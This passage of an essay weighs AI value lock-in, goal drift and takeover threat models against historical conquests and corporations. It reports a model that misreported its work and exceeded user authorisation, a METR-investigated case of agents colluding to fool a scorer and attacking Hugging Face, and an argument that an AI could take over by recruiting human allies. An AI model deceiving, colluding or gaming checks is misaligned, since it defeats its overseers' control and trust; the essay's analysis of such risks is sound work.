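Some failures are more obvious. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. The capable ones make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes goes into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovers. The meltdowns aren't clearly linked to the model running out of space for its records, so more memory alone probably won't prevent them.

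More capable models aren't always more obedient, either. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, including some inaccurate reports of what it had done (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had become better at finishing complex tasks. OpenAI had been trying to reduce "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make a model push through obstacles and also stay within its limits.

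Astra overstepped its authority, which isn't the same as slowly adopting a new goal, and OpenAI found the fault in testing before it released the model. Still, a founder would want AIs that are both determined and obedient, and one of the leading AI companies couldn't reliably combine the two.

None of this settles what AGI could do. The drift experiments gave the models goals only through written instructions, used artificial settings and lasted only dozens of steps. No one tried resetting the agents, having several of them vote, or checking them against stored originals. Finnveden and colleagues also expect stability only after a lot more work. But the experiments show that today's systems don't keep their goals automatically, and that a model that passes one test of loyalty can still fail another.

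### Can complex systems preserve goals at all?

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering in the far future, doubts that better engineering will be enough. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, he accepts that a rational agent has a strong motive to protect its goals. He quotes the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's example of a book lover whom an arsonist has altered to enjoy burning books. The altered agent would destroy what the original loved, so the original has a strong reason to prevent the change.

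Even with a motive, the agent may fail. A future civilisation may be more like an economy or an ecosystem than a single agent with clear aims. Its "goals" would then emerge from many interacting parts, and there might be no definite set of goals to store. Software is also much easier to rewrite than a brain, so without a serious effort to prevent it, AGI could make values change faster than before.

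Systems that improve themselves could also corrupt their own goals. Suppose each modification has a one in a billion chance of doing this. After a billion modifications, the chance that at least one has done so is 63%. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore wanted AI systems to prove that each change was safe before making it. Tomasik thinks such proofs would be extremely difficult for the kind of AI people are building, which learns from data and is often impossible to interpret.

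Finnveden and colleagues can reply that their institution doesn't need a proof for every change. It can test new systems, reset them, and stop improving them if the tests become unreliable. That is a good answer if the institution has no rivals, but in a race, an institution that stopped improving its systems would probably lose.

Tomasik leans towards thinking that goal preservation is hard, though he calls the question very unclear. He adds that even if it is easier than he expects, values may change a great deal before anyone learns how to preserve them, so a civilisation could lock in goals that people today would find almost completely alien. Nobody alive now would have controlled that outcome.

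Robin Hanson raises similar doubts in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that immortality doesn't produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots". He sees good reasons to doubt that AGI systems would keep their values in a separate part that nothing else could affect.

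Hanson is right that immortality isn't enough, but the comparison with software is weaker. An old program usually stops working because the machines and programs around it change, or because people keep editing it. An archived copy doesn't change. So the stored originals might survive unchanged and still be poor judges of a world they no longer understood. The institution could avoid that by keeping the world from changing, but this again requires it to have no serious rivals.

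### Would a ruler want permanence?

MacAskill expects rulers to go on entrenching their power when they have better tools, because staying in power helps people promote whatever they value. A liberal government might think it reckless to leave open the chance of a fascist takeover, and a fascist government would fear a liberal takeover in the same way. If rulers could live indefinitely, self-interest would be reason enough to entrench their power, even if they didn't care what happened after their death.

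Finnveden and colleagues add a more immediate motive. If AGI made technology and politics move much faster, people might face centuries' worth of wars and upheavals within a single lifetime. Leaders who only wanted to survive might have to make society far more stable, and once they had the means to do that, adding further stability might take little effort. Groups unsure of what they wanted could begin by preventing disasters and decide on their values later.

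But wanting to stay in power is different from wanting to fix one's values for ever. The American framers hoped their work would last, yet they included a procedure for amending it. A dictator might likewise want to remain free to change his mind, and could refuse to hand the army to a machine that would hold him to his earlier opinions. MacAskill's mechanism of escape velocity partly avoids this problem, because nobody has to want more than the next extension. It would still lead more directly to a long-lived ruler than to a fixed set of aims.

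### Would rivals allow it?

Holden Karnofsky wrote a series of essays arguing that this may be the most important century in history, because advanced AI could transform the world and might lead to societies that stay the same for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he calls the claim about such lasting stability one of the weakest in his case. He thinks technology could plausibly eliminate ageing, the turnover of generations, natural shocks and governments' inability to see what their subjects are doing. But it would not necessarily eliminate competition between societies, which could still attack each other or negotiate under the threat of attack, however advanced they become. He credits this objection to Hanson's blog.

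Karnofsky gives three reasons why competition might end anyway. Whoever first used AI to automate science might, within months, gain a lead equivalent to several centuries of progress and take control. Fear of that outcome might lead the great powers to divide up the galaxy in advance. Or settlements in space might be too hard to attack.

In his review of MacAskill, Hanson says the only scenario MacAskill offers that seems capable of giving one power permanent control is a sudden leap by a single AI, which Hanson considers unlikely. MacAskill's later essay relies less on a single AI and expects faster-than-exponential growth to turn even a small lead by one country or alliance into a decisive one. This is more plausible than a leap by one machine, but it assumes that the followers can't copy, steal or buy what the leader has, and that nobody uses nuclear weapons to stop the leader in time.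 Hanson also points out that even a ruler of the whole Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so control "forever" isn't really at issue, though that hardly matters to anyone who wants to control the next million years.

If competition continues, the result could still be predictable. Karnofsky describes three kinds of long-run future, only the first of which would give anyone full control. In the first, governments fix whatever features of society they like. In the second, military competition fills the galaxy with hard-working, aggressive beings that do little except strive for resources, which is close to Assadi's evolutionary future. In the third, events stay open, perhaps because people took measures to prevent the other two.

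### From feasible to likely

To forecast deliberate lock-in, and not only judge whether it is feasible, we would also need to know how likely people are to build AGI, align it, keep it aligned, want permanence, and overcome their rivals. If each of these five conditions had a 70% chance, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of deliberate lock-in by this route would be 0.7^5, or about 17%. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how someone could find every step plausible and still expect this kind of lock-in not to happen.

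Lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a society has to avoid it every year and may never get out once it happens. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that with any fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state, society should end up in one eventually. If the chance is one in a thousand a year, the probability of this happening within 5,000 years is over 99%. The argument assumes that the state really is stable and that the yearly chance doesn't fall towards zero, and it doesn't show whose values would win.

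MacAskill says that lasting effects from events in our lifetimes are not just feasible but reasonably likely. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. For example, if the future will be worth either 0 or 100 with equal odds, the variance is 2,500. If events this century shifted the odds to about 79 to 21, in either direction, the variance would fall by roughly a third. On his estimate, about two-thirds of the variance would remain in 2100.

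The estimate is a judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. It covers how much this century might settle, whether or not anyone intends the result. A badly designed rule for dividing up the stars could reduce the variance as much as a successful plan.

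## How does human conquest and expansion compare with an advanced AI pursuing goals?

People who fear an AI takeover usually imagine a system that pursues a goal few others share, gathers resources because almost any goal requires them, and overrides anyone who gets in its way. Human institutions have often behaved like this. Spain took silver from Peru, Dutch and English companies fought over the spice trade, and missionaries spread Christianity across most of the Americas. An AI takeover might be another conquest of the same kind. Because we know how the human conquests turned out, we can use them to see which parts of the fear have a precedent and which depend on abilities no institution has had.

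### The trading company that ruled India

On 31 December 1600, Elizabeth I granted a charter to just over two hundred London merchants and investors. The charter gave their East India Company a monopoly of English trade from the Cape of Good Hope eastwards to the Strait of Magellan, at first for fifteen years. The merchants wanted spices and, later, Indian cotton. They were too weak to conquer much. In 1686 the directors in London went to war with the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb to get better terms, and lost. The company had to apologise and pay a fine of 150,000 rupees.

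The East India Company won an empire in a war that nobody in London had planned. In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the ruler of Bengal, captured the company's base at Calcutta. Robert Clive came from Madras with troops to recover it, then conspired with some of the ruler's commanders and bankers to overthrow him. At Plassey, on 23 June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against perhaps 50,000. Much of Siraj's army stayed out of the fighting because Mir Jafar, one of its commanders, had agreed to change sides. Mir Jafar became the new ruler and paid the company about £2.5 million. Clive took £234,000 for himself.

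In 1765, after another victory, the East India Company obtained the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, home to perhaps 20 million people. These taxes replaced the silver it had shipped from England to pay for Indian cloth, and also paid for soldiers who could win more territory to tax. By 1803, according to William Dalrymple's history *The Anarchy*, the company had an army of about 200,000 men, twice the size of Britain's.

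This looks like a plan only in hindsight. A letter took around six months to reach Calcutta and a reply took just as long, so the directors often learned of a war after it had ended. Their agents earned small salaries and made most of their money from private trade, presents and plunder, so a war could make an agent rich while costing the shareholders heavily. In 1772, two years after a famine killed millions of people in Bengal, the company had to ask the government for a loan to avoid bankruptcy. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and began to supervise it. In a 1784 act, Parliament declared conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation", but the governors continued to conquer territory.

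The company's purpose changed as well. Merchants had founded it to buy pepper, but Parliament opened the India trade to competitors in 1813 and made the company stop trading in 1833. For its last 25 years in power, it only governed. In 1857 most of its Bengal army rebelled. Its other armies largely stayed loyal and helped crush the rebellion, but in 1858 Parliament transferred the company's territories and troops to the Crown.

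The East India Company had enormous influence on India but very little control over its own course. Its directors were in much the same position as people who send out AI agents today. The directors set profit as the goal, and the company's agents in India pursued it by means the directors had warned against. The agents were too far away for anyone to stop them in time.

### Five hundred men in Mexico

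In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, used three conquests from the early sixteenth century to argue that an AI could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000 inhabitants and dominated an empire of several million. Cortés talked his way into the city and took the emperor hostage. When a Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. In 1520 an uprising drove the Spaniards out of the capital with heavy losses, but they returned the next year and captured it.

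Francisco Pizarro arrived in Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised the Inca emperor peace, then killed his retinue and seized him. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to capture the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. He took several of the most important ones between 1507 and 1515, though some of his opponents had more cannons.

European technology helped, but Kokotajlo doesn't think it was overwhelming. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he points out that Spanish guns took two minutes to reload, that soldiers mostly fought with swords, and that many swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth. He partly credits experience, since Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done, whereas the Inca had never met such people. Kokotajlo calls military takeover "a diplomatic process". The conquerors persuaded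 some people to obey them, used those people to defeat others, and grew stronger with each victory. An AI could start small in the same way, perhaps by advising one human faction against another.

The usual objection is that disease decided the outcome. Smallpox probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac in the 1520s and then his heir, and two of his other sons were finishing a civil war when Pizarro arrived. In Mexico, smallpox arrived with the force sent to arrest Cortés. Kokotajlo replies that Cortés had taken the emperor hostage before the epidemic began, that the disease also killed Cortés's local allies, and that Albuquerque succeeded without help from disease. Even if disease reduced an empire's strength by 90%, an invader facing odds of 10,000 to one would still face odds of 1,000 to one.

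That arithmetic assumes that a society's strength falls in proportion to its population. A state that loses its ruler, his heir and most of its officers in a few months may lose nearly all its ability to fight. But neither empire had lost 90% of its people when it fell, because a decline that large took many decades. Disease probably explains a good deal of Pizarro's success, less of Cortés's and none of Albuquerque's.

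Local allies are a bigger problem for the idea that a tiny force overpowered a huge one. At the final siege of Tenochtitlán, about 1,000 Spaniards fought beside 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, making up roughly 1% of the army or less. The Tlaxcalans and other peoples had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and for them the war was a rebellion with foreign help. We should also be careful with stories of Spanish cunning and native gullibility because, as Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire*, Spanish writers infantilised the people they had conquered to justify what they did to them.

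Kokotajlo can accept all this, because he thinks an AI might win by recruiting allies. But the alliances also limited what the winners could do. In the discussion after his talk, one participant observed that the Spaniards at first left most local rulers in place, worked through them and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. The Spaniards took much longer to establish direct control.

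The three cases also leave out failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four members of his expedition reached Mexico. Albuquerque failed to capture Aden in 1513, so Portugal never closed the Red Sea, and by mid-century large quantities of spices were reaching Europe through it again.

Kokotajlo is right that a small group doesn't need to be more powerful than its opponents at the start. But his cases don't show how often such attempts succeed, and they are poor evidence that the winners get lasting control. Pizarro's Spanish rivals murdered him in 1541. Cortés lost the governorship of Mexico within a few years. Albuquerque learned shortly before he died that his king had replaced him with an enemy. Spanish rule in Mexico ended in 1821, three hundred years after the fall of Tenochtitlán. But Catholicism,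 which the Spanish crown meant to establish there, has outlasted Spanish rule by two centuries.

### Companies and states as artificial agents

Some writers think the comparison between institutions and AI is more than an analogy. The science fiction novelist Charles Stross (2018), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". A corporation can own property and sue in its own name. It pursues goals, and it replaces its employees much as a body replaces its cells. Whatever its purpose, it must also earn money to avoid going bankrupt or being bought by a competitor.

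AI researchers make a similar argument about machines, called instrumental convergence. They expect systems with very different final goals to seek many of the same things along the way, such as resources and their own survival. Their standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which eventually turns everything within reach into them. Stross thinks we already live among such maximisers. Carmakers, oil companies, road builders and insurers together sustain a system in which accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year, an unintended side effect of selling cars. Regulation has made cars much safer, though Stross warns that industries can capture their regulators or change faster than the law does.

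The political theorist David Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, extends the idea to states. He argues that people built states and corporations to overcome human limitations, and that they can act in ways no individual member chose. He thinks modern states are more like machines than like ancient Rome, because people can copy the design from one country to another and it works with very different people in charge. Denmark and South Korea, for example, are both prosperous modern states but have little else in common. Runciman worries that states and corporations might form partnerships with AI that leave people out.

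Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives the main reply. Arbital was a reference site on AI risk that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found. The article accepts that a company can far outperform one person at work it can divide up. No single engineer could design an airliner as good as Boeing's. But some thinking has to happen within a single mind. If a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have done little better than have its strongest player play alone. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a worldwide team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move.

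Arbital argues that corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, so companies are usually no better at it than their smartest employees, and often worse. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, reaches a milder version of this conclusion. It uses Bostrom's distinction between minds that are superior because they are faster, because they combine many smaller minds, or because they think better. Corporations are closest to the second kind, but Bostrom reserved the term "collective superintelligence" for something far more powerful than any existing organisation.

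This is a good answer to anyone who says that corporations are already superintelligent. It is a weaker objection to Runciman, who is mainly concerned with their power to act. The East India Company conquered India because it had good credit, paid its soldiers more reliably than many of its rivals did, and could replace generals who died, not because it was smarter than everyone else there. An artificial agent can change the world a great deal without being especially clever, and an AI might combine an institution's durability with abilities that institutions lack.

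### What held the institutions back

The people inside an institution want different things. Arbital points out that if a company would profit from having a rival's chief executive murdered, the managers who arranged it would risk prison, while much of the gain would go to the shareholders. Such conflicts often restrain an institution, though they can also make it more aggressive, as when the East India Company's agents started wars for their own profit. Copies of an AI with the same goal would have no private gain to seek, so they would act much more like a single-minded conqueror than the company did.

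Institutions also need willing workers. The East India Company conquered much of India with an army recruited mostly from Indians, but its power therefore depended on soldiers who could change their minds, as most of the Bengal army did in 1857. Even a ruthless tobacco company's employees would refuse to carry out a plan that would kill them. Machines that could mine, build and fight without human help would remove this restraint.

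A company might remove it too. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines an economy of automated corporations that works like a strategy game, in which players mine resources to build weapons, then use the weapons to conquer more territory to mine. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote it, admits that he "probably went too far". Still, a company run by AI with no human staff would be hard to classify as either human expansion or an AI pursuing goals. It would have the legal rights of a corporation, and its owners might know as little about its actions as the directors in London knew about Clive's.

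Institutions copy themselves badly. In 1524 twelve Franciscan friars arrived in Mexico to convert its people. They and their successors baptised millions, but the converts kept many of their old practices and fitted the new religion around them. Copies of software can be identical, although they may still diverge as they learn. Exact copies also share the original's mistakes.

Institutions are also slow. Hiring more people lets a company do more at once, but it doesn't make anyone think faster. An AI might run many times faster than a person and start new copies whenever it obtained more computers. Arbital suggests that this could turn a short lead over rival projects into a decisive one. At a hundred times human speed, two months of thinking would be worth almost 17 years. Factories, experiments and negotiations with people wouldn't speed up nearly as much, so the practical lead would be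 smaller. A company can retrain its staff and buy them better tools, but it can't redesign their brains, whereas an AI could also work on improving its own methods of thinking.

Like an AI, a corporation has no natural lifespan. Stross quotes an eighteenth-century definition that gives corporations "perpetual succession under an artificial form". But competitors, creditors or governments can end them. The East India Company kept its charter for more than two and a half centuries because Parliament renewed it, and lost its empire when Parliament took it away. An AI surrounded by stronger institutions and equally capable rivals would face similar limits. The comparison with past conquerors is least reassuring if an AI could become stronger than everyone who might stop it.

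### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI used tens of thousands of AI agents in a test of hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

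A mistake in the test had given many of the agents impossible tasks. They used the message board to look for a way to fool the automated scorer, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and those who accepted them often passed parts to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to this one. The agents also developed conventions for claiming, vetoing and stopping work. Some ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, agents even recruited others to end their own runs for this purpose.

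The East India Company rarely got such cooperation from its agents, and a single exchange of letters took about a year. But it isn't clear why the AI agents cooperated. Most of the activity came from copies of one unreleased model, so they may have worked together because they were so alike. They also had a common problem, which often leads even strangers to cooperate. Separating the two explanations would require running the same test with a mixture of unrelated models.

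The agents also didn't act as a single mind. They duplicated each other's work, and at least one recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. They shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI hadn't included.

Platformer reports that the investigation's search found only three to six agents that briefly considered telling a human. Members of human institutions are more likely to inform on each other. When Parliament put Warren Hastings, a former governor-general of Bengal, on trial in 1788, his prosecutors relied heavily on Philip Francis, who had served with him in Calcutta and hated him. An organisation made of copies of the same AI might have no hostile insider to help expose it.

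The agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigation found no evidence that they had plans beyond it. Many of them stopped on 12 July, when their runs ended. The investigators had to rely on AI systems they describe as often unreliable for much of the analysis, and OpenAI limited the period they could examine. The incident is good evidence that large groups of AI agents can quickly organise themselves for a purpose their developers didn't choose, but it provides no evidence that they could keep to a purpose for years.

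### Expansion into space

Conquerors on Earth run out of land or meet someone they can't defeat. Space would offer much more room, and Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated what using it would require in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). In their plan, machines dismantle Mercury over about thirty years and turn it into solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The collectors power launchers that send small probes to other galaxies, where each probe builds copies of itself from local material. At half the speed of light, probes could reach more than 100 million galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried the rest out of range. At 99%, they could reach about 4 billion.

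The six hours in the title are the time the Sun would take to produce enough energy for the launches. That is roughly 13 billion years of the world's present energy use, so only someone who had already built the collectors could easily supply it. Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, either. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a single group in one solar system could start to settle a large part of the visible universe on its own.

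Whoever starts an expansion might not stay in control of it. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Robin Hanson modelled how settlers would behave at the edge of an expanding civilisation. They can stay at a star and develop it, or use its resources to launch more ships. Those who reach the next stars first will found the settlements beyond, so after many generations the frontier will belong to whoever spreads fastest. A small advantage in speed is enough, since a group advancing at 51% of the speed of light would cover 10,000 light years almost 400 years sooner than a group advancing at 50%. Hanson concluded that, without coordination, settlers at the frontier might use up most of the resources they found in racing to reach more.

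This would be an evolutionary future on the largest possible scale, whether the first settlers were people or machines. Human expansion between galaxies would have to rely on self-copying probes too. But people and machines could differ in how faithfully they copied their aims. Selection needs variation. Human colonists would differ from one another, and their descendants would differ more, so some would always want to go faster. A swarm of probes that corrected its copying errors, and that all had instructions not to race, would give selection much less variation to act on. The instructions would help only if everyone who launched probes used them, since a single rival without them could take the frontier.

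That rival might come from another civilisation. In 2021, Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson published a model of fast-expanding civilisations. They assumed that life must pass several very unlikely steps before it produces a civilisation like ours. If there are n steps, the chance that a civilisation has appeared on a given planet by time t grows roughly as tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 2⁶, or 64, times as likely to produce one. Most civilisations should therefore appear much later than ours did, on planets that stay habitable far longer than Earth will.

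Hanson and his colleagues explain why humanity appeared so early in the universe's history by supposing that expanding civilisations will soon fill it, leaving no room for new ones to arise later. They fit their model to the history of life on Earth and the absence of visible aliens. They estimate that expanding civilisations already occupy 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, and that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humanity's descendants also expand, they could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The model relies on a single example of a civilisation, our own, and assumes that all expanding civilisations spread at the same speed. Others explain our early arrival differently, or doubt that it needs explaining.

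The model does not distinguish between civilisations run by biological creatures and those run by their machines. From far enough away, expansions directed by people and by an AI could look the same, with similar probes and collectors around stars. They would differ in what the probes built when they arrived. Whether people should prefer the human version is a moral question, and it assumes that a human version would remain recognisably human. In Hanson's race to the frontier, the first settlers might have human values or an AI's, but after enough generations the settlers in front would be those whose values had made them fastest.

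## Would a controlled future be better than an uncontrolled one?

If the fastest settlers take the galaxies, what they build there will depend on their values. Someone who could determine those values in advance might prevent a terrible future or create one. Some people would object to any such plan because they doubt that the living have a right to bind future generations. Judged by results alone, control is worth having only if it would lead to a better future than would happen without it.

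### The fragility of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the best-known argument for keeping control of the future. In *Value is Fragile* (Read the Sequences), he claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. He would welcome a galaxy of beings whose pleasures and life stories no human could follow, but he expects a much duller future if those goals aren't passed on.

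Yudkowsky argues that human values have many parts, and that losing just one can ruin the whole. A mind with nearly all our values except boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. A mind that cared about pleasant feelings but not about what caused them might feel that it had helped a friend without helping anyone. An unconscious machine might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure such a machine is possible, and he doesn't claim that every missing part would ruin the whole.

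Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent being would not necessarily dislike repetition, because an efficient agent needs to explore only until it finds a good enough option, and can then repeat that option for ever. He thinks our taste for novelty for its own sake is an accident of evolution.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a more formal argument in *An even deeper atheism*, part of his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. The closest he finds is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Two goals may agree about ordinary cases, but an agent with enormous power searches far beyond those cases, where the goals may disagree.

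How much good an AI does by choosing the future it scores highest depends on the errors in its scores. Suppose each score is the future's true value plus an unrelated error. If the true values and the errors follow bell curves of the same width, a future that scores ten points above average is, on average, five points better than average, so the AI still does good. If the true values follow a bell curve but a few errors are enormous, the top-scoring future almost certainly ranks first because of an error. Its true value is probably about that of an average arrangement of matter, which is worth nothing to anyone.

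Nobody has shown that small mistakes in a goal produce errors that large. Carlsmith says the argument needs much more detail on this point, and he cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special ways of being slightly different. The argument also assumes that something will push the future very hard in one direction. It is a weaker argument against a future in which many agents with ordinary powers muddle along.

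Evolution is undirected, but it has already produced something valuable in creatures who care about art and friendship. Yudkowsky can answer that evolution also produced the values we judge it by, so our approval is unsurprising. Another undirected process might produce beings who approved of something else. That seems right, but it means that "worth" here is worth by human standards, and only people who want those standards to apply will find the argument persuasive.

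### Winning and being good

Assadi makes a more modest case against leaving the future to competition. Competitive success and goodness are different properties, and although they may be related, since competition helped to shape today's world and that world contains many good things, it would be strange to assume they always go together. The best possible future could also be many times better than a merely good one, so even a pleasant evolutionary future could fall far short of it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls this danger value erosion. In an extreme case that Bostrom describes, digital minds lose consciousness because it doesn't help them compete, and a busy economy continues with nobody to benefit from it.

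This supports control only if whoever takes control will pursue what is good more reliably than competition favors it. Winning a struggle for power doesn't make someone good either. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be, and notes that futurists disagree about it.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

Some people might want to entrench their values only because they expect a rival to entrench worse ones. Suppose a government thinks that a future under its own values would be worth 60, a future under its rival's values 10, and a future that nobody had fixed 80. It would prefer that nobody fixed anything. But if p is the chance that the rival will do so, the expected value of holding back is

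10p + 80(1 − p) = 80 − 70p

This falls below 60 once p is more than 2/7, or about 29%, so a government that sincerely wants an open future could decide to close it.

The reasoning is valid, but it treats p as fixed. The rival can make the same calculation, and if it sees the government preparing to entrench its values, it has more reason to hurry. Both could then race towards a result that neither wanted. The calculation also ignores the possibility of stopping the rival without entrenching anything. Carlsmith observes that Yudkowsky and like-minded people generally expect some agent to push the future hard in the direction it favours unless civilisation collapses or people coordinate very actively. Anyone who thinks coordination has a fair chance should put p lower.

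### Mistakes that nobody could correct

Aristotle believed that some people were slaves by nature. In an earlier essay in his series, Carlsmith imagines explaining to Aristotle why that is wrong. On one traditional view, Aristotle would eventually agree. If so, and if he had prevented all later generations from abolishing slavery, he would have made a mistake by his own standards as well as ours.

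People today presumably hold some beliefs that should also be abandoned. Suppose a founder has ten important moral beliefs, each with a 90% chance of being right independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so a founder who entrenched all ten would probably entrench at least one error. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky says, one error could spoil the result. His argument therefore counts against entrenching present human values as well as against letting go of them.

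But an open future helps only if people use it to correct their errors. Assadi gives reasons why moral views might converge. Many apparent disagreements about values may be about facts, which better social science could settle. There may be moral truths that people can discover, as they discover truths of physics. Or people's values may lead to the same conclusions if everyone thinks them through carefully enough. Any of these would give later generations an advantage over us, though Assadi doesn't claim to know that any of them is true.

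Even then, progress isn't automatic. If Christopher Leslie Brown is right that the movement against slavery could easily have failed to arise, an open future made abolition possible but didn't guarantee it. An open society can also abandon a true belief. So if people are more likely to improve their values than to spoil them, the danger of entrenching errors is a good objection to fixing values now. If change is mostly random, a founder with unusually good values would have a reason to protect them, though nearly every founder would claim to have such values.

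Carlsmith also points out that people can influence later values without fixing today's opinions in detail, by leaving room for changes they would approve of after reflection. This avoids Aristotle's mistake, but somebody still has to decide whether a change comes from reflection or corruption, and a ruler threatened by a new moral idea is a poor judge of that.

### A tyranny with no outside world

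Bryan Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) deals with the worst case. Totalitarian governments, which try to remake human nature by force, killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but they didn't last long. Caplan thinks their short duration was mostly luck.

The Nazis fell because they lost a war that Hitler's own generals had wanted to avoid. The Soviet Union and Maoist China were secure while they were starving millions of people. They reformed when conditions were better, after new leaders had taken over, so unsustainable policies were not the reason they changed course. After Stalin died, Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands. Party leaders who put staying in power above everything else would have kept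 reformers like these away from the top.

Future leaders are less likely to lose faith in the system if they never see how much better people live abroad, so a regime could cut off foreign contact, as North Korea has done. But an isolated country falls behind, and eventually its neighbours can remove its government at little risk to themselves. So a totalitarian state has to let its elite see how people live abroad or grow weaker.

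A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no direct evidence that people could live better, and it could stop all progress without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help, because "Avoid all change" is an easier rule for officials to follow than judging which changes threaten the regime. A world divided between a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *1984*, would be almost as stable, since every country would look equally miserable.

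Technology could add to the danger. Caplan worries about brain scans or genetic tests that could expose secret sceptics inside the party, the people who threatened twentieth-century regimes. He also worries about drugs that might keep a dictator alive and healthy. He isn't much worried about surveillance, because those regimes controlled ordinary people well enough without it.

In a 2008 Econlib post, Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. That is about 0.5% a century, and he admits that it involves guesswork. The estimate also averages over futures in which no world government forms, so the risk would be higher if one did.

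A reader of Caplan's summary on Econlib (2005) replied that a world government would lack the foreign enemy that would-be dictators use to justify emergency powers. Caplan can't easily dismiss this point, because he cites Orwell's idea that such enemies help totalitarian regimes keep up their followers' enthusiasm. A world government may also be democratic and stay that way. Robert Wright, whom Caplan quotes, thinks safety from biological weapons is worth letting international inspectors search your freezer for anthrax.

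Caplan calls that best-case thinking, and the history he cites gives him some support. Totalitarian governments are bad at noticing disasters because their subjects are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A world government set up to deal with global catastrophes could therefore become worse at foreseeing them if it turned totalitarian, although such regimes can mobilise resources quickly against dangers they take seriously. In a paper on world government, the Cato Institute adds that dissatisfied people would have no other country to move to, which would remove a check on bad government even if it were far from totalitarian.

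The argument shows that a world tyranny could be very hard to end, but not that every kind of control is likely to lead to one. Under a treaty between independent states, for example, people could still compare their own state with others.

### Who would take control?

MacAskill worries that people who seize power may be unusually cruel. Selection can make this likely even if cruel people are rare. Suppose one person in a hundred is very cruel, and that such people are twenty times as likely as others to try to seize power and succeed. Their share of successful usurpers would be

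(0.01 × 20) / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99) ≈ 0.17

or about one in six instead of one in a hundred. The factor of twenty is invented, but a coup usually requires a willingness to betray and kill people, and that surely puts off some of the kinder candidates.

Caplan thinks totalitarian governments could have stayed in power with a small fraction of their brutality. The killing fell sharply when Khrushchev replaced Stalin, though the party and the police remained, which suggests that the leader made a large difference. But Caplan attributes the brutality mainly to the attempt to change human nature, which a leader can pursue out of conviction rather than cruelty.

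For the argument to hold over the very long run, the cruelty must also continue after the struggle ends. A completely secure ruler would have less reason to terrorise anyone, but would face no consequences for doing so and might never die, whereas death ended the rule of Stalin and Mao. The worry applies most strongly to control taken by force, because voters and treaty negotiators don't have to win a coup, though they can also choose badly.

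### Are our descendants any less alien than AI?

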